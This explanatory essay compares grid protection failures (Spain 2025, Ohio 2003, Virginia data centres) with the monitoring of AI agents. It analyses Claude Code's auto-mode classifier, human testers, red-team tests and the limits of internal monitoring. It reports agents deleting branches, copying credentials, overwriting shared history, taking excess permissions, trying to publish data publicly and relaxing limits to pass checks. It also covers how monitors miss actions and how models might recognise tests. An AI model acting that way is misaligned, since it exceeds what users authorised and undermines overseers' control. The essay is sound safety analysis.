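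Cutting off customers helps the frequency but tends to raise the voltage, because it removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and reduces the current in the lines. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, attributes the failure of the defence plans to the "overvoltage nature" of the blackout, and its diagram of causes includes a further loss of absorption by load and generators. Bialek more explicitly describes load shedding as an inadvertent loss of reactive consumption that pushed the voltage up and led to more trips. The Spanish government's investigation concluded only that load shedding may have added to the rise, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

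The direction of this effect is well founded in physics, but its size is uncertain. It cannot have started the collapse, because by the time the first customers lost power, the grid had already lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation and the cascade had passed what Modern Power Systems calls the point of no return. A quicker load-shedding relay would not have solved the problem, because it would have raised the voltage sooner.

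Rouco contrasts this with a day in December 2001, when the Spanish grid came close to the opposite kind of collapse. Demand was high, there was too little reactive support near the load, and voltages were falling. Shedding load is the right response in that situation because it relieves both the power shortage and the low voltage. The same relay action can therefore help prevent one kind of failure and worsen another.

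More inertia would not have been enough either. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". Doubling $H$ in the formula above halves the rate at which frequency falls but does not absorb reactive power.

The setting of the direct-current link with France also worsened the power shortage at the end. During the earlier swings, operators had switched the link to a mode that sends a constant amount of power, with 1,000 MW going from Spain to France, and this helped to calm the swings. After the other lines to France disconnected, the link kept exporting for about two and a half seconds from a system that was running out of power.

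Disconnection was the right outcome for the rest of Europe. Relays on the lines to France detected that the two grids were falling out of step and separated them. France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear power plant tripped, but the disturbance spread no further. The separation put the French side in a safe state but left Spain and Portugal without help. Simplex, as discussed in the case for automatic monitors, needs a safe state it can reach, and Iberia had none left by then.

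### Protection settings and hand-operated switches

The panel found that many generators' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not match the system's needs. Some plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to tolerate. Others tripped instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Plant owners have an incentive to set a low threshold because they pay for damaged equipment but bear only a small part of the cost of a blackout. The trading firms that withdrew during the Flash Crash had a similar incentive.

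Settings that followed the rules also left little margin. Spain allowed its 400-kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect was therefore zero or 5 kV. If Spain had used the 420-kV limit common elsewhere in Europe, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kV. These limits had all been approved in advance, but nobody had made sure that they were compatible.

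Bialek says the causes of many disconnections remain unknown because operators had poor information about small, scattered plants. This leaves some doubt about how much of the cascade correct settings would have prevented. The panel still wants grid operators to verify the settings and investigate even isolated disconnections in normal operation.

Spain's grid had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, which took too long. Voltages began to climb at 12:32:00. The first large trip came after 57 seconds, and the last trip before the grid lost synchronism came after 78 seconds. In that time, operators would have had to notice the rise, decide which reactors to connect, and switch them on. The panel recommends automatic control of these reactors, and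 its simulations indicate that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade.

EPRI describes a fault in Sweden in 2022 during which automatic switching helped to prevent a collapse. The fault lasted seven seconds, over a hundred times as long as the faults in Virginia, and thirty-five devices for controlling reactive power switched in quick succession. France has automated about half of its equipment of this kind. The devices need careful coordination, because they could otherwise react to each other's effects and make the voltage swing.

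There were also opportunities for slow supervision to help, hours or even days earlier. Voltages had moved abruptly on 22 and 24 April, and at about 10:30 on the morning of the blackout they came close to the 435-kV limit. At 12:22 or soon after, operators decided they needed more conventional power stations, which adjust reactive power as the voltage changes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) records that the chosen gas-fired plant would have reached its minimum output at 14:00, almost an hour and a half after the collapse.

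Rouco used a simulation to estimate how much difference earlier decisions could have made. He calculated that, on the grid as it stood at 12:30, a substation near Seville could withstand the loss of about 1,270 MW of generation before the voltage became uncontrollable. The three large rounds of trips removed about 2,000 MW. If the five gas-fired units that ran in Andalusia two days later had been running, the margin would have been about 2,760 MW. If the operators had not switched lines and reactors after midday, it would have been about 2,960 MW, though that switching also damped the swings.

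The power companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned Rouco's analysis and paid for EPRI's review. They have an interest in blaming the planning of the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, which in turn has an interest in blaming the power stations that failed to control voltage as required. ENTSO-E's panel found weaknesses on both sides. UKERC adds that Red Eléctrica had already identified the problem with the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. The renewable plants were capable of controlling voltage, but no rule required them to, so nobody had set them up to do it.

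EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor six times in three hours, and in one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. The analysis software could not keep up, so the operators may have been working from an outdated description of the grid. A person in the control room can help only with current information and options that work in the time available, and the Spanish operators had neither at 12:32.

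### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 the problem in Ohio was almost the reverse, because operators had time to act but did not know they needed to. The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the official inquiry, traces the blackout to the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. its alarm software stopped working without alerting the operators, who took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in good order.

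Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines sagged into overgrown trees. Relays correctly disconnected each one, and the remaining lines took on the extra load. Neighbouring companies and customers phoned about signs of trouble, but without alarms FirstEnergy's operators did not grasp how serious the situation was. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the wider blackout. The operators had more than twenty minutes to do this after the third line failed.

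At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay disconnected another important line, called Sammis-Star, although there was no short circuit on it. The line was carrying a very heavy current at a low voltage, and the relay's backup zone interpreted the reading as a distant fault. The relay in the earlier example would do the same if the current doubled to 2,000 amperes while the voltage sagged to 180,000 volts, since

$$\frac{180{,}000}{2{,}000} = 90 \text{ ohms}.$$

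That reading is at the edge of the backup zone, and any further increase in the current would trip the line after the delay. Its load would then move to other lines, where relays with similar settings could wrongly trip them too. This is how the disturbance spread. The task force found that backup relays disconnected several more overloaded lines. Within minutes, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

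An overloaded line can often keep running for some minutes before it overheats or sags too far, which would have given operators a little more time, but the backup zone left them about a second. Engineers had given the relays that long reach in case a breaker failed, and on that day it helped to bring down the grid.

A simpler remedy for the alarm failure is to have a separate device test the alarm system, because a monitor that is silent when all is well looks the same as one that has stopped working. If the alarm system had been required to send a signal every minute, and a bell had rung whenever the signal failed to arrive, FirstEnergy's operators would have known about the fault by about 2:15. They could then have asked their neighbours for readings or watched the lines more closely.

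### Data centres in Virginia

Customers have automatic protection too, and it can disconnect more demand than grid operators expect. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kV line in Virginia and caused a lasting short circuit. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, so breakers often try to reconnect a line after a pause. The breakers at each end of this line tried three times, and the fault was still there each time. The first attempts at the two ends coincided, so there were six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. Relays cleared each fault correctly, but the local voltage dropped to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during each one.

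About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the grid without any utility equipment disconnecting it. Data centres have batteries that take over during a voltage dip, and they normally return to grid power when the dip ends. But NERC found that many also count dips. Typically, three within a minute make the data centre switch to its backup supply and stay on it until someone reconnects it by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), calls this "3 strikes you're out". In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and stayed off for hours.

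Both automatic schemes were reasonable on their own. Reconnecting a line saves customers from long outages after a lightning strike, and three dips in a minute are a good reason for a data centre to expect a fourth. Together they caused the grid to lose as much demand as a large city might use after one component broke. If the later attempts to reconnect had come in pairs, with more than a minute between pairs, no minute would have contained three dips. But the line's owner would have needed to know about the counting rule, a setting inside its customers' equipment.

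A sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage. That evening the frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and the voltage reached 7 per cent above normal before operators disconnected capacitors to lower it. They had time because the rest of the grid stayed stable. NERC warned that the risk would grow along with data centres, and asked grid operators to study how much demand a single fault could remove.

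The risk has grown since. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported losing about 1,500 MW of demand in a similar event in February 2025 and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. In the July event, 2,970 MW disconnected first, after relays had correctly removed a failed line from service. As in Spain, the first disconnections raised the voltage enough to cause more, and another 1,099 MW disconnected. But PJM had lost demand and still had all its power stations, so its operators could reduce generation, and they restored the balance within nine minutes.

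Binding requirements have been slow to arrive. NERC set up a task force on the problem in August 2024, a month after the first event, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). As of August 2026, NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres as electricity users. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first set by the end of the year. PJM says this first set will not require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, and expects NERC to add such a rule in 2027.

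PJM had the same problem with solar and wind plants, whose owners had also set them to disconnect too readily, and it approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. One of PJM's executives pointed out that a rule about settings is easiest to apply before the equipment is connected. The first and third dips were 16 seconds apart, which is too short a time to negotiate with a data centre.

### Routine faults and AI agents

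These cases are a biased sample of how relays perform, because a blackout leads to an inquiry of several hundred pages, while a relay that clears a fault in a twentieth of a second rarely attracts attention. Even in Virginia, the grid's own relays made no mistakes in either event. Human operators are not a credible alternative for clearing such faults, since each fault would last a minute or more instead of 66 milliseconds, and the seven-second fault in Sweden shows how dangerous a long fault can be.

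Relays handle short circuits well because a short circuit has a clear electrical signature and the right response is nearly always to disconnect. They do badly when something else produces the same reading, as in Ohio, or when disconnection worsens the problem, as in Spain. For an overvoltage cascade, the panel wants defence plans that detect and respond to rapid changes in voltage. That would extend automatic protection to a failure that engineers now understand, but people would again have to notice the next unfamiliar one, probably from small incidents that did no harm, such as the voltage swings of 22 and 24 April.

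An AI agent could interpret an unfamiliar situation without a rule for it, but *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for using agents in energy systems, would keep them out of protection loops that run in milliseconds to seconds. These loops require determinism, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response, and a device that engineers can test exhaustively before use and then leave unchanged. An agent's behavior depends on what it has read, what it remembers and which tools it has, so the agent in service may differ from the one that passed the test.

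Speed is therefore only part of the objection. Even an agent that could respond within a millisecond would upset the coordination between relays, because engineers setting a backup relay have to know in advance what the neighbouring relay will do and how long it will take.

Zhang and colleagues see more use for agents in work that takes minutes to days, such as planning how power stations should run for the rest of the day, with a person approving the plan at set points. For actions taken within seconds to minutes, such as voltage control, a person would set limits on the agent and step in if the agent reached them. Operators would repeat the tests whenever the agent's memory or tools changed. They would also hold regular drills in which they withdrew the agent and checked that staff could still take over in time, which would address Bainbridge's worry about fading skills. The framework is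 conceptual, and the few existing prototypes run on simulators.

One of the failures they describe would be hard for a monitor to detect. If an agent finds no plan that meets every limit, it may relax one, and its plan will then pass a later check against the relaxed limit. They therefore propose a separate safety layer that checks the problem the agent has set itself, not the action it takes.

Events on the morning of 28 April 2025 suggest another reason for care with agents at the slower time scale. Spanish operators were already switching equipment faster than their analysis software could assess the results, and an agent could easily switch it even faster. The agent would need to wait for a new analysis after each step, as EPRI says operators commonly do. It would be safer to have an agent compare the protection settings of thousands of power plants with the rules and send the discrepancies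 to an engineer, who could spend days on each.

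## Automatic review of AI agents' actions

An AI agent's monitor, unlike a relay, has to determine what a command would do and whether the user wanted that. AI control researchers develop safeguards meant to work even if the model behind an agent is untrustworthy. But much of the public evidence about monitors in daily use comes from an ordinary product, Claude Code's auto mode, which is mainly meant to stop an agent from going further than its user intended.

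Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. Agents have deleted branches (separate lines of work in a shared code repository) after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Before auto mode, Claude Code's main protection was to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93 per cent of these requests.

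Many users also found ways to avoid the requests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and nearly all of those permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. An automatic monitor therefore often reviews actions that no one would otherwise have reviewed.

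### From a command to a verdict

Suppose the wholesaler's programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" in the repository that holds the payment program. The agent first lists the branches on the shared server. Listing changes nothing, so the fixed permission rules allow it without a check. The agent then writes a command that would delete every branch whose name matches a pattern, including some that belong to colleagues.

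The programmer may have already given the agent standing permission to run some commands without review. Auto mode keeps narrow permissions, such as running a code formatter, but suspends broad ones while it is on, because they would let the commands most capable of doing damage bypass the classifier. Schneider's proof about monitors assumed that every relevant step passes through the monitor, and suspending these permissions is an attempt to make that true. Anthropic concedes that its list of permissions to suspend will always be incomplete.

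The fast check, which has instructions to block when in doubt, flags the deletion command. The slower check then reasons through more than twenty rules about what to block and a short list of exceptions, and finally assesses whether the user authorised the action. The classifier blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

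Both checks receive only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't influence the verdict. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may include instructions planted by outsiders. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions.

A classifier that receives a request to delete test records and the matching command, but not the contents of the folder, has no basis for blocking the command even if the folder also holds 40 genuine orders, as in the earlier example. Anthropic has since begun to give its classifier selected facts, such as a list of unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them. Each addition solves the problem for only one kind of command, which somebody has to foresee.

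After a block, the agent can continue the task. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed without trying to get around the block. It might then show the programmer the list of branches and ask which ones to delete. If the blocks continue, the decision eventually returns to the user. If no user is present because the agent is running as part of an automated script, Claude Code ends the process instead.

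Agents can also start other agents. The second agent's monitor treats the first agent's instruction as a request from a user, so anything the instruction asks for appears to be authorised. Claude Code therefore checks a task when the first agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the human user said. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, and if it finds a problem, it adds a warning but keeps the results.

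### Misses and false alarms

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and the third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overreaching actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
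|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The lower row describes the classifier as users get it. A false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent sounds much better than a miss rate of 17 per cent, but what a user experiences also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The expected results are

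$$10 \times 0.83 = 8.3 \text{ dangerous actions stopped}, \qquad 10 \times 0.17 = 1.7 \text{ missed},$$

$$9{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \text{ harmless actions blocked}.$$

So the classifier stops about 8 dangerous actions, misses 2, and blocks 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks are false alarms, even though it correctly allows 99.6 per cent of harmless actions. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be almost 50 false alarms for each correct block.

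This ratio is acceptable here because a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once, but it would be intolerable for a market-wide halt. If the classifier wrongly refuses to let the agent install a program it needs, the agent can often reach the same result another way or ask.

Without the slower check, the same 10,000 actions would produce about 850 false alarms and 0.7 misses. The slower check therefore removes about 810 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. As with the white vans, whether this is a good exchange depends on the harm from a miss, which here must be less bad than about 780 needless interruptions. Losing a morning's work on a branch plausibly is, but leaking the wholesaler's customer list is not.

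A single setting for both would be a poor compromise, and Anthropic has partly separated them. By August the classifier had a category of actions that it is designed never to approve, whatever the user has said, including sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An organisation can add its own prohibitions to the category. The most serious errors are therefore covered by rules set in advance and the rest by the classifier's learned judgement, although the classifier still has to recognise that a command belongs in the category.

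In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to the code. The agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the changes, which can destroy other people's work. The classifier took the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

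A person should be able to correct this kind of error. The programmer knows what she meant by "clean up" and could answer the question in a few seconds. Better reasoning by the classifier may not be enough, because her few words could fit several intentions.

The 17 per cent figure is also uncertain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, and by the usual statistical standards the true rate for similar actions could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic found these cases because an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Overreaching actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

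A miss rate matters more when an agent can try again. If an agent made three dangerous attempts in succession and the classifier missed each with a probability of 17 per cent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%.$$

The real figure should usually be lower, because an agent that follows its instructions looks for a safer way after the first refusal. But the calculation shows why the number of retries needs a limit. Claude Code's limit of three consecutive blocks would cause few unnecessary interruptions if false alarms were independent, since three in a row would occur only once in about 16 million sequences. They probably aren't independent, because an agent that has met a false alarm is likely to propose something similar next, and the classifier may misjudge that too.

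In March, Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully reviewed every action. It wrote that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic has nevertheless made it the default, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It justifies this largely with evidence that careful review is rare.

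### The study of 1,053 testers

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. At some point in each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

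The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The published totals are enough to work out how many commands both stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands and raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but somebody would have had to answer every permission request in every session.

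The testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those that it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. The commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too, so even a human and a machine can make some of the same mistakes.

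The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits what Bainbridge wrote about vigilance, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, they missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so rest breaks and task rotation would still have let most of them through.

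The rate for human review in general could well differ from 13.6 per cent. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A programmer whose own work is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The commands were also plainly dangerous, so anyone with the relevant skills who read one properly should have recognised the problem. The study was therefore a better test of attention than of judgement. People should have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant, but the study couldn't measure this because the testers were carrying out tasks that somebody else had set. The classifier's 89 per cent may overstate its ability for the same reason. In March, an earlier version caught 83 per cent when the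 difficulty was to determine what users had authorised.

Real sessions provide some support for automatic review. In May and June 2026 Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety software had already flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. The agent had done something as serious as deleting rows from a live database without an explicit request in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did. For example, developers who work on live databases may prefer to approve each action themselves, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm whichever mode was safer. The comparison still favours the classifier, and it comes from people working on their own projects.

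Two outside companies tested the system against deliberate attacks. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against taking 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

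The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in outside material could make an agent harm its user. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4 per cent if all the attempts were independent, or about 4 per cent if repeating a scenario added no information. The result is also weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even with auto mode's checks switched off.

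### Plans and single actions

Users of Claude Code reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests, but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval before it starts work.

Even careful reviewers could have a low refusal rate for single actions. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9 per cent. The planted commands are stronger evidence of inattention, because the right answer was always to refuse them. The 39 per cent of plans that users sent back weren't necessarily dangerous. A user may send back a plan because she wants a different design or because the agent misunderstood the task. But she has to read the plan to do so, which suggests that the same people pay much more attention to plans than to single actions.

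There are several likely reasons, although Anthropic's figures don't separate them. The user sees a plan while she still has the task in mind, and it describes the work in terms of her goal. A permission request may be the fortieth of the afternoon and contain code whose purpose isn't obvious. Reading a plan also takes less time. If a task requires 100 actions and each approval takes 10 seconds, the user spends almost 17 minutes on approvals, and the agent has to wait for each one. A plan for the same task might take three minutes to read.

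Approving a plan could also help with the classifier's main weakness. Suppose the wholesaler's programmer approves a plan to delete six named branches from the shared server. The classifier no longer has to infer what "clean up" covers. It can compare each deletion command with the six names, and a command to delete a seventh branch is outside the plan. The programmer uses her judgement once, when she has time, and software can apply the result as a constraint on every later action.

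Reviewing an agent's plan can't replace checking its actions, because agents run into obstacles that the plan didn't mention. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent had to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public website for sharing code. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the original plan to upload the report. In another incident, the goal was also harmless and the problem was a single step. An employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

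A human reviewer can also be more useful if a monitor first reduces the number of actions she sees. In the example with 10,000 actions, the classifier blocks about 48, of which 8 are dangerous. If she reviewed only those 48, about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand, which is frequent enough to keep her attention. She could release the 40 harmless actions, but she would not see the two dangerous ones that the classifier had allowed. By default, auto mode sends most blocked actions back to the agent, but a company could send them to a person on systems where a false alarm or a second attempt would have serious consequences.

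For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. This recommendation is consistent with its evidence only if such reviews are rare and users treat them differently from routine requests. A programmer who has to approve fifty commands a day on a live payment system will probably have the same detection rate as the tired testers.

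### How far to trust the monitors

Developers also monitor how their own staff use AI models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides this monitoring into two kinds. Asynchronous monitoring examines records of a model's actions afterwards. Blocking interventions take effect beforehand, and include restricted environments, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that can refuse an action. Asynchronous monitoring comes too late to stop an individual harmful action, but it can reveal a pattern across many sessions that wouldn't be visible in any one action.

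The report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Part of its argument is that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones. This argument is only as strong as the methods of detection. Finding no serious misalignment is reassuring if monitoring and tests would reveal it nine times out of ten, but it is much weaker evidence if they would reveal it only half the time. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

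METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

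Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change during its checks. The review's criticisms concern monitoring inside the company and don't contradict the figures for auto mode. They are a reason for caution about claims that monitoring would catch a capable model that was deliberately hiding its actions. Models' limited capability also provides some protection, but this will weaken as models improve, and safety will then depend more on the monitors.

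Many monitors now rely on what a model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's researchers expect this to become less effective because, as models improve, they do more of their reasoning internally without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The proposed answer is to monitor the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already uses such monitors in production, but Lindsey wrote in December that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Taylor and colleagues at AISI found that AI models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes this shortcoming more important.

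Auto mode is partly protected from this trend because its classifier never reads the agent's reasoning. The classifier can block a command to delete the shared branches whether or not the agent has written down why it issued the command. But it can't recognise a harmful purpose behind actions that each look acceptable. Anthropic expected monitors that read the reasoning to catch such cases, and they will catch fewer if the reasoning no longer appears in writing.

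For now, the evidence supports automatically approving routine actions by an agent whose likely faults are haste and misunderstanding, but it doesn't support removing other protections because a monitor is present. For example, the wholesaler could let Claude Code edit the payment program in auto mode and still deny it the password to the live bank account.

### A breaker that never tripped

Auto mode returns control to a person after repeated blocks. Other systems have similar arrangements, but including one in the design does not guarantee that it protects anyone. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) documents one such arrangement in unusual detail, in a trading agent that has run since August 2026. The agent trades at live market prices with simulated money. Fixed code monitors its holdings and enforces limits on orders. Each night, an AI model reviews the day and proposes changes to the agent's trading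 rules.

For two and a half weeks, every change proposed by the nightly review waited for approval from the operator, who is also the paper's first author. He approved four and rejected two. Both rejected changes had passed all the automatic checks, and both would have meant buying shares near the current price after a rise. He rejected them because he believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and that it was better to wait for a lower price. The checks could not have rejected the changes on these grounds, because they only test whether a change follows the rules, for instance that it doesn't give the agent more authority.

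One of the approved changes fixed a limit that had never worked. The rule was supposed to stop the agent from buying more of a share once the holding reached 12% of the portfolio. It required the holding to be below 12, but the strategy recorded sizes as fractions, so a fifth of the portfolio was 0.2 and no holding could ever reach 12. The rule was visible to anyone who opened the file. The nightly review found the error, and the operator approved the correction.

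The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to make each decision, and one took more than three days. He then let changes from the nightly review take effect without his approval, as long as they passed the same checks. Over the next five weeks the system applied 56 changes, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. The agent added 19 new rules in that time, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. He may have had reasons other than thinking them wrong, but he was still reviewing rules, now about a week after they took effect.

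During this period the system had a circuit breaker. If the account fell more than a set percentage below its highest value, changes to the rules would again need the operator's approval until he reset the breaker. The account never fell that far, so the breaker never tripped, and Zhang describes it as "untested by events".

This description is right, and the five weeks without a trip are not evidence that the breaker works. The rule of three needs trials without a failure, and there were no trials here because the breaker is tested only when the account crosses the threshold. The five weeks are equally consistent with a working breaker, a threshold in the wrong units, like the limit of 12, or a program that had stopped checking the account, like the alarm software in Ohio.

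The breaker wasn't designed to detect the kinds of incidents that did occur. For several days, all four of the agent's live strategies had draft status, so nothing monitored them. Their stop-losses, the rules that sell a share when its price falls too far, were inactive, although every page displayed the strategies as normal. On another occasion, the broker's system replied without an order number. The software still recorded the orders as submitted, which used up five single-use rules on trades that never took place. The operator discovered both problems himself. A breaker that measures losses would have reacted to the inactive stop-losses only after falling prices had caused the losses they were supposed to prevent.

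Even a working breaker might not have helped much. It would have stopped the agent from changing its rules, but trading would have continued under the existing rules. That is safe if a recent change is about to make things worse, but not if the rules already in force are causing the losses. The operator would also have had to respond faster than his median of 8.8 hours, and in worse conditions. Zhang notes that a person might be more vigilant with real money at stake, or more anxious and inclined to interfere.

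A drill could settle some of this. The operator could feed the breaker a false account balance below the threshold and check that the next change waits for approval, that a message reaches him, and that he can reset the breaker afterwards. Ten successful drills would still leave an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate, which is high but better than no bound. The first drill would also reveal faults such as a wrong unit.

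Claude Code returns to the user after three blocks in a row, and that step needs a test of this kind too. The 1,053 testers met a dangerous command among routine requests, without warning. An interruption from Claude Code is a warning, so a user may look harder than the testers did. But she may not have looked at the session for hours, and may approve the action to get the work moving again. A researcher could measure this by planting dangerous commands at that point and counting how many users refuse them.
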